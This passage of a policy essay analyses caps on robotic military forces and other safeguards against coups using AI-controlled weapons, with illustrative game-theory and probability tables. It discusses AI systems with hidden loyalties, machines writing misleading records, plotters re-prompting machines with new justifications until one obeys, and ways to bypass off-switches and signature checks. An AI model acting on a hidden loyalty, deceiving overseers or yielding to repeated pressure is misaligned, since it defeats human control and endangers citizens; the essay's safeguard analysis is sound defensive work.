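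These officials' reasoning extends to a limit on the robotic share of a force, though none of them was discussing one. The National Interest's *China Is Preparing for a Robot-Led Taiwan Invasion* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It describes Chinese field tests of four-legged "robotic wolves" that can reportedly scout ahead of infantry, clear obstacles and carry supplies, and concludes that the United States and Taiwan must deploy robots faster to preserve deterrence. Setting the same cap on the robotic share of each force would do little for Taiwan, because China has about 2 million active troops, more than ten times as many as Taiwan.

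### Who could build the machines

A rival needs factories to take advantage of another country's restraint, and China has them. According to Urbanski, Chinese companies installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. Chinese firms had nearly 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. The two leading firms, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000, while all American manufacturers combined sold fewer than 500.

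Modern wars use up machines quickly, which favours large producers. Ukraine uses about 200,000 drones a month, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. Urbanski estimates that Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, while the Institute for Economics and Peace's website, Vision of Humanity, says it built nearly 5 million drones. The Pentagon's drone initiative had ordered 22,320 systems by mid-2026 and received fewer than 3,000. In the war with Iran, cheap drones forced American forces to fire interceptors that cost millions of dollars each. The United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles, and Urbanski says replacing them will take four to five years.

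These production figures overstate how many robots could fight without people. Most of Ukraine's drones have pilots, and Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies. The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) says that the Chinese army's four-legged robots still have a limited role in combat and that China depends on foreign suppliers for some precision gears and motors. Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year. That would be about 2.7 million a day, and it is hard to believe that any country could supply enough explosives for them. Even a small fraction of that number would far exceed what the Pentagon is buying.

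### Autocrats who fear their own armies

An authoritarian ruler has another reason to automate, because the army is often the most dangerous threat to his position. Hill and Gerras argue that autonomous systems would give such a regime more central control over operations and make it less dependent on soldiers who might challenge it. They expect this, along with demographic decline and fear of the United States, to push Russia and China toward automation. Supporters of a cap want to preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders, but an autocrat might want to remove it.

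There is some evidence of this motive in China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests since 2022 and found that it was developing prototypes of AI that could pilot combat vehicles and strike targets. Hiebert reports that the researchers think political leaders' growing distrust of their officers is part of the motivation. He adds that Xi Jinping's purges have removed more than half of the army's top officers since 2022. But procurement requests are weak evidence of motives, because an army that expected to fight the United States might have made the same requests.

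Robots would not make an autocrat entirely safe, because people would still have to maintain the machines and update their software, and any of those people could betray him. A ruler who has just purged his generals might also hesitate to give their successors thousands of machines that would carry out any order. He would probably keep control himself, with a small loyal staff, so foreign governments would face a robotic force under one person's command.

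Whether an autocrat would accept mutual limits on robots depends partly on why he is automating. If he only fears falling behind, a rival can offer to hold back too. That offer would not be enough if he wants robots to protect himself from his own officers, though he might still sign in return for money, prestige or the lifting of sanctions.

### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows when mutual caps could work. Two countries each decide whether to cap their robotic forces or to automate without a limit. The payoffs are illustrative:

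| | Country B caps | Country B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A caps** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: 4 − *k* |
| **Country A automates** | A: 4 − *k*, B: −6 | A: −1 − *k*, B: −1 − *k* |

A country that automates alone gains a military advantage worth 4, while its capped rival loses 6. If both automate, neither gets ahead and each loses 1 in the arms race. The expected domestic cost of automation, including the added risk of a coup, is *k*. If a successful coup would cost a country 100 on this scale, and automation made one 3 percentage points more likely, that risk alone would add 3 to *k*.

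Suppose that B caps. A gets 0 by capping and 4 − *k* by automating, so it does better by automating if *k* is less than 4. Now suppose that B automates. A gets −6 by capping and −1 − *k* by automating, so it does better by automating if *k* is less than 5. There are then three cases:

| Value of *k* | Each country's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 4 | Automate, whatever the rival does | Both automate, although both would prefer mutual caps |
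| Between 4 and 5 | Do the same as the rival | Both cap or both automate |
| Above 5 | Cap, whatever the rival does | Both cap |

When *k* is between 0 and 4, the countries are in Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma. If *k* is 2, for example, each ends up with −3 when it could have had 0.

Between 4 and 5, the result depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that B will cap, as A sees it. Capping gives A an expected payoff of −6(1 − *p*), and automating gives it *p*(4 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)(−1 − *k*), which simplifies to 5*p* − 1 − *k*. Capping is therefore better when

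*p* > 5 − *k*.

A needs to be more than 50 percent sure that B will cap if *k* is 4.5, and more than 80 percent sure if *k* is 4.2.

People who agree about the military facts could therefore disagree about a cap because they assume different values of *k*. Someone who thinks automation would make a coup 1 percentage point more likely would want to automate even if the rival held back, while someone who thinks it would add 6 points would want a cap even if the rival automated. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk. In a country where junior officers regularly seize power, automation might even make a coup less likely, which would make *k* negative.

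The game also assumes that whoever decides cares about the whole country. Suppose that *k* is 6 for the country, so it should cap its share of robots regardless of what its rival does. A president who would gain from a loyal force may ignore the domestic harm and automate as if *k* were 0, and can truthfully cite the military advantage. This is a reason for a legislature to make the decision, since its members would be among the victims of a coup.

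An autocrat who wants protection from his officers might act as if *k* were −2. He then gets 1 if both countries automate and 0 if both cap, so he would reject mutual caps even if he were certain his rival would comply. A democratic rival with a *k* below 5 would then do best to give up its cap and automate too.

### Speed, escalation and the cost of going to war

The game treats an arms race as a small loss, but it could be a large one if robotic forces made war more likely. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close to each other during a political crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack and may lose its machines if it waits. It could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and start a battle neither government wanted. Nobody could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact.

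Something similar has happened with civilian software. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. Automated trading also contributed to a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, before safeguards suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority could suspend a battle between two countries this way.

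A mistake by autonomous drones may already have affected a NATO country. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, but the Financial Times reports that the Latvian military had discussed the possibility that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the wrong one by themselves. Latvia supports Ukraine and had no reason to retaliate, but the same mistake by a Russian drone could have caused a serious crisis.

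Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is less sure that AI will make war more likely. He writes mainly about nuclear weapons and says there is too little evidence for an empirical assessment. He uses "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which no country feels pressure to start or escalate a war unless it deliberately wants to. Fast conventional war could undermine this if a nuclear-armed government feared losing before it had time to think. The government might then prepare to launch missiles on the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide when to fire. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a related warning from Horowitz that a country fighting at machine speed may lose sooner as well as win sooner.

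Horowitz argues that armed forces have reason to be careful because they want weapons that work, and leaders because they want to control escalation. Nuclear powers also already plan for a possible conventional defeat. He expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. To reduce the risk of accidents, he suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. His proposed agreement would not limit how many robots a country had.

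Robots could also make leaders more willing to start a war on purpose. Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed weapons reduce the political risk of using force, especially in democracies, because fewer soldiers die. Cheap swarms that can attack from many directions are also hard to defend against, which favours whoever strikes first. A cap might make a country less tempted to attack, but it would also leave that country more vulnerable to a neighbour without one.

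A share cap would do more to keep war politically difficult than to prevent accidental wars. A few hundred fast drones could start a war by accident, and almost any cap would allow that many. Fighting a long war with few casualties would take a much larger robotic force, so under a strict cap a government would also have to risk soldiers' lives.

### What two wargames suggest about deterrence

RAND ran a wargame on autonomous systems and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just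 as fast.

The machines escalated the conflict in ways that the players had not expected and could not manage. The fighting went on to kill people, although the researchers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Wong says that it became "a different game" after the first deaths.

RAND found that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker who kills soldiers has to expect a stronger response. But it found that other countries might not see a switch from crewed to uncrewed weapons as a weaker commitment. Players in RAND's game tried to signal their resolve by changing how autonomously their machines operated. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. RAND called the work exploratory, and a single game can show that something is possible but not how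 likely it is.

A wargame at George Mason University offers some evidence that a country can invite an attack by looking cautious. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes how players representing China attacked Taiwan's Kinmen and Matsu islands when an AI played the US National Security Council, but backed down when people played it. The AI had signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, while the human council seemed more willing to act aggressively. The players were responding to apparent resolve, and the researchers did not compare the number of robots on each side. All the players on the Chinese team were American, so they may have misjudged what Chinese leaders would do.

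A country that adopted a cap might therefore need to show its resolve in other ways, such as stationing soldiers where an invader would have to fight them. That would work only if the country had enough soldiers.

### Caps on both sides

Reciprocal caps are the most direct answer to the fear of falling behind. The game above is played once, but real rivals can respond to each other for years. Suppose that a government values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. If it breaks the agreement, it gains 4 − *k* for one year. Its rival then automates too, and both get −1 − *k* in every later year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

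*d* ≥ (4 − *k*) / 5.

With *k* at 2, the government needs to value next year only 40 percent as much as this year. If the rival takes three years to notice, the requirement rises to about 74 percent, so verification matters a great deal. The calculation also assumes the rival survives long enough to respond. If the first country to automate could win a war in the first year, as Milley's phrase "potentially decisive" suggests, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

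Mutual caps would remove each side's advantage from speed, numbers and resistance to jamming, since both would give up the same things. They would not help a country that is short of soldiers, and both armies would still send people on missions that robots could do. They also would not satisfy the autocrat whose *k* is −2. The formula gives 1.2 for him, which means he would have to value next year 1.2 times as much as this one, and no government does.

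A country could also adopt a cap unilaterally, with a law that raises the limit if a named rival's robotic force passes a certain size. This would address the worry about a permanent disadvantage, though the country would always be somewhat behind its rival. It would also give the executive a reason to exaggerate the size of the rival's force, and the intelligence agencies that estimate it usually answer to the executive. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring an independent review before the limit rose.

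### Suspending the cap in wartime

Suspending the limit in wartime would help in a long war, when an army loses soldiers faster than it can train new ones, and would save lives in later battles. But it would do much less to deter a surprise attack, because an enemy decides whether to attack based on the force that exists on the first day.

Suspending the cap would also be useless if nobody could make the robots. At the rate Ukraine uses them, the small drones the Pentagon planned to buy over two years would last less than two months. Companies build factories when they expect orders, and a strict peacetime cap would reduce orders. The Pentagon's slow deliveries suggest that new production would not start quickly.

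A government could pay companies to keep spare production lines ready, or store robots without batteries or weapons. Either measure would make suspending the cap more useful in a war, but would also make a breakout easier. Strengthening deterrence in this way therefore weakens the cap's limit on what a leader could do in a few weeks.

### Exemptions for air defence and forces abroad

The objection about speed is strongest in air defence, where a person may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. Exempting air defence from the limit would answer the objection there, and weapons that can only shoot down aircraft and missiles are of little use for occupying a parliament. The Patriot shortage shows why an army might want many cheap automatic interceptors, and the exemption would let it buy them without counting them towards the limit.

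The exemption would not help with attack drones or ground robots, and drafters would have to define it narrowly. Altmann and Sauer note that some defensive systems can automatically fire back at the source of an attack, which makes it harder to separate defence from offence.

An exemption for forces abroad would suit the United States better than most countries. The US could keep robotic units in Japan or on ships in the Pacific, where they would help to deter China, while the cap applied to forces at home. Those missions would keep most of the military benefits of robots, including fewer casualties. Anyone plotting a coup with these robots would first have to persuade ship and aircraft crews to bring them home.

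Taiwan, Ukraine and South Korea would gain little from such an exemption because they expect to fight on their own territory, yet they have some of the strongest reasons to use robots. Their governments would have to choose a higher cap, rely on other safeguards against a coup, or accept a weaker defence. An ally could station its own robots in one of these countries, but a foreign government would then control part of that country's defence.

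### When relying on machines is a weakness

Supporters of a cap can also argue that an army with too many robots would fight badly. Speakers at the RSIS workshop said that success in battle depends on leadership, training and professionalism as well as technology. Urbanski cites Stanford University's finding that AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. These household tasks are a poor test of attack drones, which only have to find and hit a target, but a more relevant one for robots that would have to search buildings or hold a town.

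Robotic forces are also vulnerable to supply disruptions. According to Urbanski, China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone and robot motors, and it has been tightening export controls on rare earths since 2025. An American army that replaced many soldiers with machines would depend more on materials from the country it was most likely to fight. Keeping human units would give it some protection if China stopped the supply, although its missiles and aircraft need Chinese minerals too.

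Britain's plans suggest that a moderate cap might do little to weaken armed forces for some time. The government plans to spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems over four years, less than 2 percent of a total defence investment of £298 billion. By 2030 it wants up to 24 autonomous armed drones to fly alongside the army's Apache helicopters. Its future navy would combine crewed ships with uncrewed missile and radar vessels. Spending is an imperfect measure, but a force built on these plans would not soon reach a 25 percent cap on robotic combat units.

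The argument from military weakness counters the claim that any cap must damage deterrence, but not the objections about lives or troop shortages. It also depends on how well the robots fight. While robots are worse than soldiers at most tasks, a sensible army will limit its share of them anyway, so a cap does little to weaken it. If robots become better than soldiers, commanders will want to exceed the cap just as it starts to protect against a coup. A legislature would probably find it harder to keep a cap at that point than to pass one now.

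## Other safeguards against misuse of robotic forces

A legislature could set rules on who can direct military robots, which orders the robots will carry out and who can stop them, without limiting how many the armed forces own. Most proposals of this kind come from the list of candidate rules at the end of Davidson and colleagues' report and from Forethought's later policy ideas. These safeguards would generally reduce military strength less than a share cap would, but most depend on software and procedures that a plotter could change, bypass or switch off.

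### Separate officers

Putting small groups of machines under separate officers, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, mainly guards against a command structure that favours one person. It also slows the force down, because ten officers have to coordinate by radio, possibly through enemy jamming, while a single program can redirect a whole swarm at once.

The officers are a check only while they are human and free to refuse, so they stop being one if they let an AI assistant pass on orders for them. A president could also dismiss a reluctant officer and give the access codes to a loyal one. When China's leaders replaced General Xu in 1989, the new commander still needed thousands of soldiers to march, whereas an officer who took over 2,000 machines would need only the codes. A law could make the machines ignore a new officer for a day or two unless the previous one had died, but that exception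 would give a plotter a reason to kill the previous officer.

An officer who refuses to join a coup would still have armed machines and could use them against it. This would work like counterbalancing and carry the same risk of civil war.

### Approval by several people

Another option in the report is to let a large group of machines fight as one force but require several people to approve its orders before they take effect. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. For example, each official could have a secret digital key, and the machines could check for enough valid signatures before acting.

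Requiring more approvals makes a coup harder but also makes it harder to respond to an attack. Suppose that five officials hold keys. Each would approve an unlawful order with a probability of 20 percent, and in a surprise attack each has an 80 percent chance of being reachable in time. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that an unlawful order passes | Chance that a lawful order passes in time |
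|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Three looks like a reasonable compromise with these made-up numbers. But if the president had appointed two loyalists, only one of the other three officials would need to approve, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The protection therefore depends heavily on who chooses the key holders. In the United States the president nominates senior officers and officials, so lawmakers would have to rely mainly on the Senate's power to reject nominees.

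A court veto protects against a coup only if robotic forces must wait for a judge's approval before acting. In an emergency, American surveillance law lets the attorney general authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once and apply to the court within seven days. If a robotic force could also act for seven days before a judge reviewed its orders, the veto would be useless against a takeover that lasts one night. Waiting for approval might be acceptable at home, where large operations should be rare, but it would be dangerous at the front.

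Shared approval does little against machines with a hidden loyalty, which could ignore the signatures. It would make hacking somewhat harder, because an intruder would need several keys to send a false order, but one who could rewrite the machines' software could remove the check.

### Several suppliers and several AI developers

To guard against hidden loyalties, Davidson and colleagues propose that armed forces buy from enough suppliers that corrupting one of them would not enable a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers to design and pilot the machines. Auditors would have to find out which models wrote the software for each machine. That would be difficult if several companies had adapted the same openly available model.

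Splitting the purchases may not be enough even if the developers are independent. With four equal suppliers, a plotter who corrupted one would control a quarter of the machines. Davidson thinks 10 percent could be enough for a plot to succeed if the other machines did nothing. They would therefore have to resist, which conflicts with a rule that machines stay inactive when the law is in dispute.

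Davidson described a stricter arrangement to AXRP, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another company's AI can shut it down. He thinks two separate companies would provide much of the protection, because their systems could also check each other for secret loyalties. Suppose each company's AI has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised. A coup would require both to be compromised, and the chance of that is 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single AI. But either AI could sabotage the army by stopping the robot from fighting, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19 percent.

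The same variety helps against hacking. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which shows how far a problem in one shared component can spread. Variety also raises prices, makes repairs harder and means that machines may not work well together. If one developer were far ahead, the army would also have to use weaker AI in part of its force.

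A government that merged AI development into a single national project would lose this safeguard completely. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a project unless it was needed to reduce other risks. They accept that it could slow the race between companies and make models easier to protect from theft.

Davidson also suggested that AI companies send copies of their models to a secure store, where auditors could examine them years later with better methods. A plotter could not then destroy the evidence by deleting the original. Comparing hashes would show whether the stored copy matched the model in use. The prospect of facing a court later might deter an executive, but less so if the executive expected to control the courts by then.

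### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". The threat of prison or a lawsuit can deter a human official from breaking the law, but not an AI, so its designers would have to build in the restraint. The proposal would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless somebody had shown that they rigorously follow the law. The paper is mostly about agents that work through a computer, though it mentions that they might operate military drones.

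Earlier legal scholars generally assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that current AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. Davidson and colleagues include obedience to the law among their own rules, which they say would help against every path to a coup.

How a machine should decide what is lawful is much less clear. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would tie its decision to a human authority. But many legal questions about the executive branch never reach a court. The machine would also have to ignore illegitimate influences on a case, such as a bribe to a judge. Davidson suggested on AXRP that the machine assume the Supreme Court's judges act in good faith, because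 otherwise it would join a coup if the judges did.

An executive coup is the hardest case because the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. A president's lawyers could therefore declare an unlawful order lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could constitutionally require machines to refuse to follow such an interpretation, but leave the question open. Letting judges decide would create another risk, because one judge might be able to change how every machine behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, could hear such disputes first.

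A plotter could also keep giving a machine new justifications for an unlawful order until one worked. If the machine refused 99 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A justification that deceived one machine would probably deceive every machine with the same software, whereas soldiers have different opinions and sources of information. To limit repeated attempts, machines could lock after a refusal and report it. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems alert independent people whenever somebody asks for help with a coup.

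Reviewing records afterwards is a weaker protection for weapons than for office software. Davidson and colleagues note that one bad response from a military AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They concluded in April 2025 that armed forces should not deploy such systems until the technology was far more robust.

Robots that wrongly refused lawful orders would also weaken a force in battle. With an error rate of 1 percent, they would refuse 100 of every 10,000 lawful orders, and an enemy could try to cause more refusals with false reports of civilians or a forged court ruling. An army could reduce this problem by having robots refuse orders on legal grounds only for a short list of domestic acts, such as detaining lawmakers or closing a court. Forethought mentions a similarly narrow rule, that government AI should not help to undermine the constitutional order, but says it would be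 hard to assess whether an AI was doing so.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, worried that machines that always follow the law could prevent illegal political breaks that turn out to be good. He pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that this might happen. He said that a country that automates its military will, in effect, decide beforehand which side the machines take in a constitutional crisis. An oppressive government could also use law-following robots to enforce oppressive laws.

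*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for AI. An act that is harmless when one person does it might cause harm at superhuman speed or scale, and concepts such as criminal intent are hard to apply to AI. O'Keefe and his co-authors respond that a court could infer intent from an agent's instructions and reasoning, or that a rule could forbid the act regardless of intent. The second approach works well for coups, since robots that surround a parliament do the same damage whether or not they can be said to intend it.

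The idea of training machines to follow the law is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their arguments without claiming a consensus. Such training would also give little protection against a hidden loyalty that the tests missed.

### A ban on use against people at home

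A ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens is simpler than a requirement that the weapons obey the law in general, because a machine would have to identify its location and the people it faced but would not have to interpret the constitution. The ban would hardly restrict an army fighting abroad. In a war on the country's own territory, it would also protect any citizens who fought for the invader.

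A ban on firing at citizens would still let robots block the doors of a parliament, close bridges or jam telephones. People inside the parliament might not want to test whether the robots would shoot. A stricter ban would keep armed robots out of all domestic operations except defence against an invasion.

Such a ban would keep robots from firing on soldiers who resisted a coup, since those soldiers are citizens too. Davidson and colleagues would exempt fights against hostile AI systems, so loyal robots could also oppose robots under the plotter's control. But the plotter might first label the loyal robots as hostile. Davidson and colleagues want many independent groups to test the machines for such loopholes before deployment.

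Unlike the Posse Comitatus Act, a ban built into the machines' software could work even if the person giving the order did not fear prison. It would fail if that person could also order a software update, and it would do little against hackers or hidden loyalties, because those also involve tampering with the software.

### Off-switches

Davidson and colleagues recommend that people be able to shut down autonomous weapons remotely, through a mechanism that does not depend on the AI behaving as its developers expect. For instance, a separate circuit that the AI software cannot control might cut power to the weapon. This could stop machines that had revealed a hidden loyalty, and perhaps hacked ones.

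Whoever holds the shutdown switch gains power over the whole force. A president with sole control of it could disable the robotic units that opposed a coup and leave the others running. A foreign enemy who broke into the system could disarm the country at the start of a war. Three people could share control, with at least two having to agree to a shutdown, and each switch could cover only part of the force. These measures would make misuse harder but would also slow an emergency shutdown.

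A plotter could block a remote off switch by jamming its signal. Machines could instead be built to stop unless their authorisation was regularly renewed. To prevent a coup, the interval between renewals would have to be a few hours at most, but an enemy could then disable robots at the front by jamming them for that long. An army could set a short interval for machines at home and a longer one for those abroad. This would suit the United States much better than Ukraine, which is fighting on its own territory.

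Armed forces may also weaken a lock that they fear will fail in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the air force had for years set the unlock code for its Minuteman nuclear missiles to eight zeros. The air force denies it. If commanders would do that with nuclear missiles, they would probably be tempted to do the same with drones. People outside the unit that uses the machines would therefore need to test the off-switch regularly on randomly chosen ones.

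### Oversight of weapons development

These rules for existing robots would not prevent a company or a president from secretly building new ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore want both the executive and the legislature to supervise AI-driven weapons research once it becomes powerful enough. Companies and outside auditors would test whether AI systems were becoming dangerously good at military research. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at military research, so progress in AI research could serve as an early warning.

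They suggest that in the United States, Congress could issue subpoenas, pass regulations or attach conditions to government funding. The executive branch could require reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over industry for national defence. Oversight takes time and increases the risk of leaks, but it need not reduce the number or quality of weapons that eventually enter service.

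Overseers can act only on what they know about, and much of this work would be secret. According to Forethought, legislatures often lack the access and capacity to supervise government AI. Contracts often forbid companies to retain data on how the government uses their systems, so the companies may not know either. Forethought wants the government to log its use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have software report suspicious activity to an oversight body such as a congressional committee. It also wants national security whistleblowers to be free to talk to Congress.

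Forethought argues that AI could be easier to audit than people, because it creates records that other AI systems can search. This is probably true when an agency cooperates, but a plotter would try to keep the work out of the records, and an AI with a hidden loyalty might write misleading ones. Physical inspections of factories would be a useful check, and so would employees who could report a secret order for weapons parts.

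To protect against hacking, Davidson and colleagues propose using powerful hacking AI to find and repair weaknesses in government, military and AI company systems before that AI becomes widely available. Several people would have to watch this work, because someone who finds a weakness can keep it secret and exploit it later.

### How the safeguards compare

Davidson and colleagues match most of their rules to the path each one mainly blocks. The ratings below are broader judgments that also cover a share cap. They assume a country applies each measure properly and without the others.

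| Safeguard | Command structure favouring one person | Hidden loyalty | Hacking | Secret build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate human officers | Strong | Weak | Weak | None |
| Approval by several people | Strong | Weak | Some | None |
| Several suppliers and AI developers | Weak | Strong | Some | None |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Ban on use at home | Some | Weak | Weak | None |
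| Off-switch | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Oversight of weapons development | Some | Some | Weak | Strong |
| Share cap | Some | Some | Some | Weak |

Having AI refuse unlawful orders gives some protection against a secret build-up, because the AI that designs weapons or runs a factory could refuse to help. If the president alone controlled the off-switch, it would no longer protect against a biased command structure. A country would need at least three of these measures for a strong defence against a biased command structure, hidden loyalties and secret build-ups, and it would still need good computer security against hackers.

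### What a cap would add

Against each of the four paths, some other measure works better than a share cap. But a cap keeps human units, which do not fail for the same reasons as the software. A leader could remove the domestic ban, the signature checks and the legal refusals from every robot overnight with one update, whereas disbanding 60 human battalions would take months and everyone in them would notice.

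Suppose a country has three software safeguards, and each independently fails in 10 percent of coup attempts. All three would fail together in only 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that a single cause defeats them all, such as an emergency decree or a compromised developer, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 percent. A fourth software safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to about 2.0 percent, while a human force that stopped half of the remaining attempts would reduce it to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever a shared cause of failure is much more likely than several separate failures.

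Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the measures to help, partly because many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. They also point out that a government cannot change an AI supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this protection look weaker, because a government can penalise a supplier or look for one with fewer objections. Forethought proposes putting limits on autonomous weapons into law instead of leaving them in a Pentagon directive.

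Human units could provide the resistance that a cap is supposed to preserve only if they had weapons that work against drones, and radios and ammunition that a plotter could not cut off. If their officers all relied on the same AI adviser as the robotic force, a plotter could mislead them too. Their soldiers would also have to expect others to join them. De Bruin found soldiers more willing to resist when a new regime might disband their units. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have little need for human units, which is one reason to think some soldiers would resist.

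A law requiring a minimum number of human units near the capital could provide much of this protection without limiting robots. That might be enough while the robotic force is small, but a share cap would require the human force to grow along with the robotic one.

Some argue that armed forces should wait until their AI is far more robust. As a compromise, a legislature could begin with a low cap and raise it as machines passed independent tests of whether they obey the law, resist hacking and are free of hidden loyalties. The country would then rely more on human soldiers while the other safeguards were less reliable. The executive would have an incentive to press for easier tests, so it should not choose the testers. Even honest testers could miss a well-hidden loyalty, which is a reason to keep some human units however well the machines perform.
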